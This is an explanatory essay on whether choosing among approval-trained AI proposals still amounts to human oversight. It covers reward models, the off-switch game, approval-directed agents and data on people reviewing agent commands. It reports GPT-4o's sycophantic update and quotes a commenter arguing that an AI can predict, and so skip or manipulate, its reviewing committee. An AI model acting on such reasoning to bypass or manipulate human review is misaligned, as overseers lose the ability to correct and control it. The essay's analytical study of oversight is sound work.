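# When choosing among AI proposals trained to win approval still adds human oversight

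## Choosing from proposals trained to win approval

Many AI systems offer a person several options and let them make the final decision. For example, an email assistant suggests three replies, a coding tool writes four versions of a fix, or a shopping agent fills a basket and waits for approval. Here the AI system is the proposer, the person is the selector, and the options are the menu, which may include "none of these". People commonly count the selector's decision as human oversight because someone outside the system can still steer or stop it.

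However, developers train most of these systems partly on human approval. If a system has already learned what people approve of and shows only options they are likely to approve, a person's final choice among them may seem redundant.

Suppose a client emails a freelance designer to say that his website came two weeks late and that he will pay only half of the $2,000 bill. Her email assistant offers three replies: an apology with 20% off, a request for full payment that cites the contract, and a suggestion to talk by phone. She can send any of them, or reject all three and write her own.

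### How a system learns what people approve of

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists answering emails among the tasks that have no ready measure of success. The paper proposes to learn the measure from people's feedback and then train a system to score well on it. It assumes that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it, though it admits exceptions, such as questions with a yes-or-no answer. The designer relies on the same assumption when she chooses among three letters to her unhappy client, since picking the best one is easier than writing one. If her question were whether to sue, a choice between "yes" and "no" would not help her much.

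The feedback usually takes the form of comparisons. A judge reads two replies to the same email and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method, give the practical reason: people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. The judges' picks then serve to train a reward model, a model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. It gives every reply a score r, and the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two replies A and B into a probability:

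P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the apology scores one point more than the firm reply, the formula predicts that judges will prefer the apology 73% of the time. A two-point gap raises that to 88%, and equal scores make it 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual picks as probable as possible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a recent family of reasoning models, gives a typical recipe. It starts with a large language model, adds an output that produces a single number, and trains it in one pass through a set of human comparisons.

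Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to every reply's score leaves all the predictions unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. Comparisons alone can teach a reward model that the apology beats the firm reply, but not what score makes a reply good enough to send. A developer who wants the system to recognize when all three drafts on a menu are bad needs another source of information to set that threshold.

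The formula also treats all judges as one judge. Real judges differ in expertise, attention and values, and as Liu and colleagues point out, ignoring this can bias the scores. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven openly available reward models with survey answers from dozens of demographic groups. Some models matched people overall much better than others did, but the groups matched better or worse tended to be the same across models. So "what people approve of" is shorthand for a prediction about some pool of judges, who may or may not resemble the designer.

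### From a score to three drafts

A developer can use a reward model in two ways. One is to train the proposer against it. The system writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original system, and a number τ sets the weight of that penalty. Liu and colleagues show that, at the ideal end point of this training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the reply's score. Suppose the apology and the firm reply were equally likely at the start, the apology scores one point more, and τ is 0.5. After training, the apology is about 7.4 times as likely as the firm reply. Halving τ raises that factor to about 55. Some newer methods skip the separate reward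 model and adjust the system directly from the comparisons, but their basic version has the same ideal end point.

Human approval is rarely the only thing that training rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company sets the rewards for ChatGPT by considering whether users like an answer and whether it is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for its models.

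The other way leaves the proposer unchanged and filters what it writes. In best-of-n, the system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe this as standard practice where nobody can check an answer against a known truth, as with a reply to an unhappy client. With sixteen candidates and no ties, the winner outscores a fresh seventeenth draft with probability 16/17, or 94%. An assistant that offers a menu can keep the top three of the sixteen and discard the other thirteen before the designer sees any. Even the third-best draft outscores a fresh one with probability 14/17, or 82%.

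Those percentages measure predicted approval, and whether real people would agree depends on the reward model. Sriraman and Block find that if the reward model agrees closely enough with the true preferences on typical pairs of answers, best-of-n with a well-chosen n wins comparisons about as often as any method that uses the same samples and scores. But a very large n starts to favor drafts that exploit the reward model's faults. In a test on school mathematics problems in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell.

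An approval-optimized proposal is an option produced by either process, or by both in turn. All three of the designer's drafts are approval-optimized proposals. She makes a live choice about what to do with them, meaning a choice made by a person at the time of decision. The reward model could only predict that choice from earlier choices by other people.

### Added value and checks

Her choice adds value if it makes the outcome better on average, and it is a check if it makes a bad proposal less likely to go through. People often confuse the two. Both are judged against what would happen without her, and the natural comparison here is an assistant that sends its top-scoring draft without asking her.

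Suppose the assistant writes three drafts for each of a hundred replies she sends over a year. In 98 cases, all three drafts are sound, and she picks the one whose tone suits the client, so people pay a little sooner and come back a little more often. In the other two, every draft contains a polite sentence conceding that she broke the contract. She doesn't see what the sentence means in law and sends the draft that reads best. Her choices added value over the year, but they weren't a check, because the same number of damaging letters would have gone out without her.

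Suppose instead that one top-scoring draft in a hundred contains a blunder that would cost her $1,000, and she notices it half the time. That saves her an average of $500 per hundred emails. In the other 99 cases, she tends to take the gentlest draft because she dislikes conflict, and it gives away $6 more than the top-scoring one would have, which costs her $594. Her choice is a real check because it halves the chance that the blunder goes out, but on average it leaves her about a dollar worse off per email than if she had let the assistant send its top-scoring draft. She may still want to keep the step because, like insurance, it reduces her risk of a large loss.

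Her choices can add value without providing a check. The value comes mostly from ordinary days and small differences between decent drafts, while a check depends on whether she recognizes the bad draft when it arrives. A hundred good picks in a row are weak evidence that she will. User satisfaction is limited as evidence in the same way. When OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of users in 2025, the test seemed to indicate that they liked it. The company released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later, because the model flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

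The case for live choice rests mostly on three situations. In the first, an editor has several strong drafts and picks by her own standard, as when the designer takes the reply that sounds most like her. In the second, the selector has private knowledge, meaning relevant facts that the proposer lacks. For example, the client admitted on the phone that he had sent his photographs ten days late, but this isn't in the email thread. In the third, the selector vetoes a rare bad option, as when one draft in several hundred includes another client's confidential rates and the designer refuses to send it. An editor's taste mostly adds value, while a veto is useful as a check. Private knowledge can serve either purpose. What the designer learned on the phone might help her choose a slightly better letter, or it might keep her from apologizing for a delay that the client caused.

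### Where people make these choices in 2026

Coding tools come closest to the pure form. In Cursor, a developer can give one task to several models at once, each working in a separate copy of the project. Cursor's documentation recommends the feature for picking the strongest result before applying any changes. Cursor's announcement adds that another agent comments on the results, so the developer can also use an AI system's comments when choosing. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, introduces it as a way to explore solutions and "pick the best approach". Both products call the feature best-of-n, a term that technically refers to selection by a score, though here a person makes the final selection.

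Drafting tools and personal agents often give the user a single proposal to accept or refuse. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, look for useful work while their owner is busy. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, retells the company's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Dots can also make purchases, each of which requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

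The best current figures on what such approvals achieve come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code can ask its user for permission to run a command or for approval of a whole plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests but reject 39% of the plans. Neither rate is enough to establish whether the approval step acts as a check on the agent. Nearly all the commands may be harmless, in which case approving 97% of them is about right, and a user may reject a sound plan because she wanted something else.

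In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission request, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a model that sorts commands into those to allow and those to block, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human review was better than no review, but it was a weak check, and weaker late in a session. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Human review also added almost nothing to the classifier, because people refused only six commands that the classifier let through. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

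Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was handing most approvals to the classifier, and the test left out much of what a selector might contribute. The testers had no project of their own at risk. They worked in a prepared environment and were unlikely to know anything about that environment that the classifier did not. Each request showed them a single command, with no alternative to compare. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on.

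## The argument that the final choice is redundant

Suppose the designer's assistant can tell which of its three drafts she will pick. It could send that draft without asking her, and the client would get the same letter a few minutes sooner. Applied to any proposer and selector, the argument has six premises:

1. The proposer predicts accurately what this selector would choose.
2. The selector judges by the standard used in training.
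3. The selector knows nothing relevant that the proposer lacks.
4. The selector's preferences have not changed since training.
5. The choice only reports a preference that already exists.
6. The prospect of a choice does not affect what the proposer puts forward.

Conclusion: the live choice changes nothing worth having.

### Why the conclusion follows

A live choice can change which proposal goes ahead, what the selector wants, or what the proposer offers. Premises 1 to 4 rule out the first. If the assistant correctly predicts which draft she would pick and sends it, the client receives the same letter. If she would have refused all three, an accurate assistant predicts the refusal and sends nothing. Under premise 5, choosing doesn't help her work out what she wants, so she loses nothing by skipping it. Under premise 6, an assistant that never faced her review would write the same drafts.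 She might still want to decide for herself whatever the result, but that is a reason to value choosing itself, not its effects.

Premises 2 to 4 would be unnecessary if we knew the assistant could always predict what she will choose today, but a developer can only measure its accuracy on choices people have already made. A year of correct predictions is a good guide to her choice about today's email only if she still uses the standard the assistant learned, still wants what she wanted then, and hasn't just heard something important on the phone.

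The conclusion can also hold when the results are bad. If she would have approved a letter that concedes a breach of contract, an assistant that predicts her choices perfectly would send the same letter.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a version of the argument for a single proposal. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. It aims to benefit the person but is unsure of U, the action's value to her, where stopping is worth zero. If she allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

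Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

Suppose the assistant estimates a 90% chance that a letter would gain the designer $100 and a 10% chance that it would cost her $200. Sending it at once is worth $70 on average. Asking her first is worth $90, because she would stop a bad letter, so Δ is $20. If the chance of a bad letter falls to 1%, Δ falls to $2, and when the assistant is certain, Δ is zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) similarly finds that a system learning from a person's choices has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what that person wants.

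Asking can even do harm if she makes mistakes. If she stopped every bad letter but also rejected a quarter of the good ones, asking would be worth $67.50, less than sending the letter at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to its passenger, a toddler on the way to preschool.

### Which premises fail most easily

Premise 3 covers everything the selector knows, so a single fact can make it false, such as the client's admission on the phone that he sent his photographs late. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that even a robot that knows exactly what a person values may lack a key fact and choose something she knows to be disastrous.

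Premise 1 is a matter of degree, and measured accuracy is still well short of perfect. Some researchers study this accuracy using digital twins, which are language models that are given information about a person and predict her answers to new questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 71.7% for one set of twins. That is about 88% of people's own consistency when they answer the same questions twice, which implies that people are consistent roughly 82% of the time.

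Much of this accuracy may come from knowing how people in general tend to answer. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built from rich individual data scored 0.748 for accuracy, while twins built from demographic facts alone scored 0.746 and random guessing scored 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models could predict answers to personality questionnaires with low average error, but their predictions stayed close to what they would predict for anyone. An assistant that predicts this way has learned what designers usually send, which is less than premise 1 requires.

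Reward models have similar trouble with individual users. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model predicted which answer suited a particular user with less than 76% accuracy in every subject area. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with human ratings of personalized answers. Trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another, though, and the paper concludes that ideally the user should judge. Newer models may well do better on all of these tests, which could strengthen the argument.

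The other premises fail in more specific cases. An editor may want something that the training judges didn't reward (premise 2), and a person may change her mind after the developer has collected the data (premise 4). She may find out what she wants only by comparing the drafts (premise 5), or the expectation of a review may prevent some proposals from being offered (premise 6).

### Who is right in the other five cases

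Suppose the assistant correctly predicts the designer's choice 95 times in 100. In those 95 cases, the same letter would go out without her choice. Her choice changes the letter only in the other five, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether she or the assistant is right in those.

Suppose that in two of the five, she picks roughly at random between equally good drafts. In two more, she picks a gentler draft because she dislikes conflict, giving away $100 each time and gaining nothing. In the last, the assistant predicts she will send the apology with 20% off the $2,000 bill, but because of the phone call she asks for full payment and gets the extra $400. Her five departures from the prediction earn her a net $200. If the last case had been another choice between equally good drafts, the assistant would have been just as accurate, but her choices would have cost her $200.

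A system can also be highly accurate without predicting any refusals. If the designer approved 95 of every 100 letters, a program that always predicted "approve" would be right 95% of the time but would never stop a letter. For a veto, the useful measure is the share of refusals the system predicts.

Some disagreements are noise in the person's own choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the comparisons over several sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6% to 20% of the time. Some changes may reflect better thinking, and others tiredness or inattention. A system that always predicted a person's usual answer would be wrong whenever the person departed from it, so a 5% error rate could be the lowest achievable.

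When the disagreements are noise, the prediction can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgments, without using the true diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula matched the true diagnoses better than they did. The typical gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31, and came from applying the psychologist's own strategy consistently. Goldberg quotes a 1966 paper by Dudycha and Naylor that had already recommended removing the human once researchers have captured his strategy, and using the strategy to make the decisions.

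This is good evidence for the redundancy argument where premise 3 holds. Goldberg's task nearly guaranteed that premise, because the psychologists and the formulas worked from the same eleven scores and nobody had met the patients, whereas the designer has met her client. The formulas also lost their advantage when Goldberg averaged the judgments of all 29 psychologists, which removed most of the individual noise. The average correlated at 0.35 with the true diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for the formula fitted to that average.

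A system can also treat a choice made for a good reason as a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows orders literally with one that infers from the orders what its owner wants and acts on that estimate. If the robot's model of its owner is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average, and better if she sometimes gives mistaken orders. But if the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot may do better to obey. In the designer's case, the two gentle letters looked like mistakes because they cost her $100 each. They may have been worth the money if she was protecting a friendship with the client, and an assistant whose model leaves out friendship would miss that reason.

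### Letting a prediction make the choice

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed an "approval-directed agent", which replaces the human's choice with a prediction. For each possible action, the agent estimates the rating its human overseer would give after considering the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, so the overseer need not see the options.

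Christiano offered approval-direction as an alternative to giving a powerful system a goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem from them. He argues that an approval-directed agent with a careless overseer would merely do careless work, and someone would soon notice. The drawback is that the agent acts only on what looks good to both it and its overseer. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

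This design differs from premise 1 because it predicts what the overseer would say after considering an action "at length". Christiano suggests a few hours of thought, while the designer may spend a minute on a letter. An agent that predicted the designer's considered judgment would sometimes overrule her quick one, and on reflection she might agree with the agent.

Christiano also describes how an agent can go wrong by choosing the action most likely to be rated best. The agent estimates that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. The ratings need to reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay. Even then, the agent lacks a fact that the overseer could have supplied if asked. The design does allow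 the agent to ask, since the overseer might rate "consult the overseer" highly.

In a related design of Christiano's, *human in the counterfactual loop*, the system consults a person before each decision with a small probability, such as 0.001%. Either way, it predicts what she would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. The probability stays above zero because the system may need real answers to learn from and because a person who never reviews anything loses the skill. An assistant that handled a hundred emails a year would consult the designer about once in a thousand years. The design makes more sense for someone who oversees thousands of machines.

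The same essay suggests a way to test whether the person or the AI's prediction is right when the two differ. Researchers could record the circumstances of each decision, have people deliberate about it at length afterwards, and see whether the quick human judgment or the AI's prediction came closer to the conclusion they reached. If the predictions usually came closer, the case against automating the decision would be much weaker.

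### The committee that need not meet

A commenter made the redundancy argument about a whole committee in the comments on a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which recommends combining human and AI judgment to oversee advanced systems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the post, found that using the AI's confidence to choose between its rating and a human's worked better than relying on either alone when the task was to check facts in AI answers.

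On questions of human values, the post went further and claimed that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. The commenter, addressed in the replies as Charlie, objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. Sophie Bridgers, replying for the authors, restated the claim to say that people are "definitionally the source of information about human values", even if that information is hard to get from them. She described a process in which people deliberate over a series of questions, an AI drafts a constitution for itself from their answers, and the people review the draft.

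Charlie accepted the restated definition but not the need for the review. Charlie argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict the committee's verdict and use the prediction as its feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee does not need to meet. Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one the AI predicts as part of its own decision-making.

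The definition, which Bridgers put forward before Charlie made this argument, doesn't answer it. Even if people are the only source of information about their values, an AI may have learned enough from them to predict their next verdict. The definition does settle who is right about what people want. If the designer, thinking clearly, says she doesn't want a letter sent, no prediction can show that she wanted it, though she can still be wrong about whether the letter will get her paid.

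Bridgers and colleagues answered the committee argument by asking how anyone would know that the AI's predictions were accurate, since finding out would take some form of human input. They agreed that further human input "could be more limited" if the predictions passed, but they expected some monitoring to continue because values change and a system might behave differently in use than in tests. They also said they were mainly concerned with training, evaluation and monitoring, and less with real-time decisions. Their answer is therefore a good reason to ask the designer about some of her emails, to check whether the assistant still predicts her choices, but not to have her approve every one.

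## How much a choice can add

The number of drafts the designer can choose from strictly limits how much information her choice can convey. How much her choice changes the outcome depends on the stakes and on how often she has a good reason to choose a draft other than the one the assistant would have sent.

### Selection in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n options conveys at most log2(n) bits on average. The designer can pick one of three drafts or reject them all, so she has four possible answers and conveys at most two bits on average. The limit would be the same if the assistant had written a million candidates before keeping three, because she could still give only one of four answers.

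The limit applies to anyone who influences a result only by selecting. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies and releasing them. She can't edit their genes, so any message a colleague outside reads in a fly's genome must come from her choices of which flies to breed. If she can reliably produce any of 1,000 distinct varieties, she can send about ten bits. She makes these choices over many generations, and the designer could also convey more by choosing repeatedly, for example ten bits over five rounds of four drafts, with each new round based on the designer's last pick.

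Predictable choices convey much less information than the limit. If the assistant can predict her pick 95% of the time, and the other three answers are equally likely the rest of the time, each pick conveys about 0.37 bits on average. The Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission requests convey at most about 0.19 bits per answer.

Even when her choice among four drafts conveys two bits, it changes the mix of letters sent out by less than that. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that keeping the best of n random drafts shifts the mix of outputs by at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, measured as KL divergence. For four drafts, that is 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits. The rest of the two bits describes the three drafts she rejected, which never reach the client.

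Adding drafts is an inefficient way to get more out of selection, because each extra bit requires doubling their number. Wentworth (2021) makes this point about hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*. Finding a one-in-a-million person takes 20 bits of selection and therefore about a million candidates, whereas the work of training someone in several skills is only the sum of the work for each skill. Training a proposer has a similar advantage. 100,000 comparisons can convey up to 100,000 bits about what people approve of, so the designer's two bits look negligible beside what the assistant has already learned.

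Measuring a choice in bits leaves out how much is at stake. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring an achievement by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, expressed in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit.

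The designer can likewise use her two bits to choose among four ways of signing off or to make a choice that determines whether she loses a client. She may also supply information that the assistant can't. It can narrow a million possible letters down to an apology and a demand for payment, but the right choice between them may depend on what the client said on the phone.

### The value of information

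The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting on what is already known. It is measured in the same units as the outcomes, such as dollars, so it reflects how much is at stake, which a count of bits does not.

The client has already agreed to pay half of the $2,000 bill. Suppose the assistant has two letters for such cases. Option A demands full payment. Nine times in ten it brings in the remaining $1,000, but one client in ten takes offense and cancels a later job, which leaves the user $2,000 worse off. Option B offers to split the difference and always brings in $500.

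If nobody knows which kind of client this is, A is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. B is worth 5, so the assistant should send A. A designer who can tell the clients apart sends A to the nine in ten who will pay and B to the one who would take offense. Her average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, so her choice adds 2.5, or $250 per letter. The whole gain comes from the tenth client, for whom B is better than A by 25.

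Real selectors make mistakes. Let d be her detection rate, the share of bad cases in which she switches to B, and let f be her false-rejection rate, the share of good cases in which she switches to B needlessly. Each detection gains 25 and each false rejection loses 5, so her choice adds

0.1 × 25 × d − 0.9 × 5 × f = 2.5d − 4.5f

If the selector catches 80% of the bad cases and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, she adds 1.55. If she catches the same 80% but rejects half of the good ones, she loses 0.25. If she tosses a coin, she loses 1. Because good cases are much more common, her detection rate must be more than 1.8 times her false-rejection rate for her choices to help. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A selector with that detection rate would do harm in this example if she also rejected more than about 7.6% of the good cases.

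These losses arise because the designer's rejection is final even when it is a poor guide. They do not contradict the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers expected value. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the theorem's main conditions. The learner must maximize expected value and be certain to update its beliefs correctly, and learning must not change the available options or what anyone wants. The theorem therefore covers someone who hears a warning and then takes the best action in light of it. An assistant that knew how often the designer's warnings were false, and was free to ignore them, would never average less than 7.

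Higher stakes raise the value of her knowledge, but only up to a point. If an offended client cost her 40 instead of 20, A and B would both be worth 5 on average, and knowing which case holds would add 4.5. If he cost her 200, it would still add 4.5, because a sensible assistant would send B to everyone and she would only need to spot the nine clients who could safely receive A. This assumes that the assistant has the losses right. If it believed the loss was 20 when it was really 200, it would keep sending A, and her choice would add 20.5. Much of the case for a veto over rare disasters depends on the assistant misjudging losses in this way.

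The designer also has to know something the assistant doesn't. If the assistant had a transcript of the phone call, her knowledge of the call would no longer add anything. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the equivalent point about advice from AI, which may help novices but add almost nothing for an expert who already knows what the AI knows.

### The off-switch game

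The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the same structure, with "do nothing" in place of option B. Their Theorem 1 gives the robot's gain from letting a person who never errs decide whether it acts. That gain depends on how uncertain the robot is about U, the action's value to that person.

The table below assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 1.

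| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking a person who never errs | Refusal rate at which asking an erratic person stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 12% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 38% |

When the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain falls by a factor of almost a hundred. At 0.5, the gain is less than half a percent of the action's average value, so even a tiny drawback to asking, such as taking a few seconds of her time, could cancel it.

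The last column comes from a model of human error in the same paper. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), so she errs less often when more is at stake. She is almost always right if β is close to zero and chooses almost at random if β is very large. When the mean μ is positive and the standard deviation is σ, asking her is no longer worthwhile once β exceeds σ²/(2μ). The column expresses this threshold as the share of actions worth exactly 1 that she would wrongly refuse. A fairly confident robot should stop asking someone who refuses even one such action in 3,000, while a very uncertain one should keep asking someone who refuses more than one in three.

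Theorem 2 in the paper shows why. With a normal belief, the gain from asking is

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how sharply her chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot is certain, σ is zero, so the first term vanishes and she loses value every time she overrules it. The same is true if she decides at random, because S is then zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief and to people who err at different rates on good and bad proposals. The expression 2.5d − 4.5f is a special case of the paper's more general expression.

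A developer can't increase the real benefit by making the robot doubt itself more than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful.

Asking can also fail because the assistant misunderstands the answer. Neth takes an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and booking at once is worth 40 while asking first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mistake a "yes" for a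 "no" or the reverse. With these numbers, Rob should book without asking if it mishears more than about 31% of her answers in the first case, or more than about 1.2% in the second.

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything she needs to judge the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each side its own partial view. They prove that the machine loses nothing by never asking her if her observations add nothing to its own, and that it loses nothing by always asking if its observations add nothing to hers.

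When a human and an AI assistant each know something the other doesn't, the assistant's best policy may be to ask only some of the time. In one example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows whether the deletion program is a legacy one made for 1.0 or a modern one made for 2.0. The wrong program does little harm on version 2.0 but crashes version 1.0. If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing which program it has. She should then refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the legacy program without asking and asks only about the modern one, the average rises to 1.75. She still refuses on version 1.0 when asked, but she no longer blocks the legacy program, which works there.

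In later models, the person also decides whether to look at all. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, the machine can act or ask, and the person can trust it or step in. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information on both sides. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. Grabbing the top item at speed is worth −840 if the bracket is damaged and 430 if it is sound. The operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects the grab to be worth 49. She would step in only if she put the chance above 34%.

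So she would trust the robot even if it asked. Since asking costs 100, the robot goes ahead and the stack falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, being asked would raise her estimate past 34%, and she would stop the grab. An approval prompt that appears before every action can't warn her this way.

### Boundary regret

The operator switches actions when her estimate crosses 34%, so news that raised it from 30% to 33% would improve her forecast without changing her decision. For the designer, B becomes the better letter once the chance that the client takes offense exceeds one in six, or about 17%.

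Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, build a measure on this idea. A model has a belief about a case and picks the action that is best under that belief. A person then contributes what she knows, and the belief changes. Boundary regret is the loss from keeping the model's action anyway:

boundary regret = value of the best action under the new belief − value of the model's action under the new belief

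Boundary regret is zero when the model's action is still the best one. Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting the person equals her expected boundary regret over everything she might contribute. This holds because her possible contributions, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the model's original belief. The model's action is therefore worth the same on average whether or not anyone consults her, and any gain must come from cases where she changes the action. In the designer's example, the boundary regret is 25 when she learns that the client would take offense and zero when she learns that he would pay. The average is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, the same figure as before.

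Now suppose she has only a hint. A phone call will either raise her estimate of the chance of offense from 10% to 15% or lower it to 5%, with equal probability. She will know more after the call, but she will send A either way, so the call is worth nothing for this decision. A different call has a one-in-four chance of raising her estimate to 25% and otherwise lowers it to 5%. At 25%, A is worth 2.5 and B is worth 5, so she switches and gains 2.5. That call is worth 0.625 on average, or $62.50.

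Shah and colleagues tested the distinction on 500 chest X-rays. They paired an AI classifier with five radiologists, who had judged whether the images showed each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. For each radiologist, they took the majority vote of the other four as the correct answer. Across the 25 pairs of radiologist and condition, adding the radiologist's judgment made the predictions considerably better than the classifier's alone.

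They then varied the value of correct decisions while keeping the images, the classifier and the radiologists' judgments the same. In the first of three schemes, treating a sick patient and leaving a healthy one untreated counted equally, so it was best to treat when the chance of disease exceeded one half. The second scheme valued treating a sick patient five times as highly as leaving a healthy one untreated, which lowered the threshold to one in six. The third reversed that weighting and raised the threshold to five in six.

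Under equal values, radiologists' judgments tended to have more decision value in the cases where they improved the prediction more. The correlation averaged 0.48 and was positive in all 25 pairs. The average fell to −0.05 with the boundary at one in six. With the boundary at five in six, 18 of the 25 pairs had no boundary regret, and the average correlation in the other seven was −0.11. The change was clearest in the tenth of cases where the radiologist disagreed most with the classifier. Under equal values, about 11% of those disagreements had no decision value. That share rose to 97% with the boundary at five in six, because the classifier rarely gave a probability high enough for a radiologist's opinion to move it across the boundary.

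Shah and colleagues compared ways to choose which images a radiologist should review when only 10% could be reviewed. Under equal values, with a correct decision worth 1, choosing cases by predicted boundary regret gained 0.088 per image. A simpler rule, choosing the cases closest to the classifier's own boundary, gained 0.074. Choosing the cases where the radiologist would probably be most informative gained 0.046, little more than the 0.039 from choosing at random. With the boundary at five in six, no method gained more than about 0.003. Statistical evidence that a model lacks some human knowledge is therefore not enough to justify a review step.

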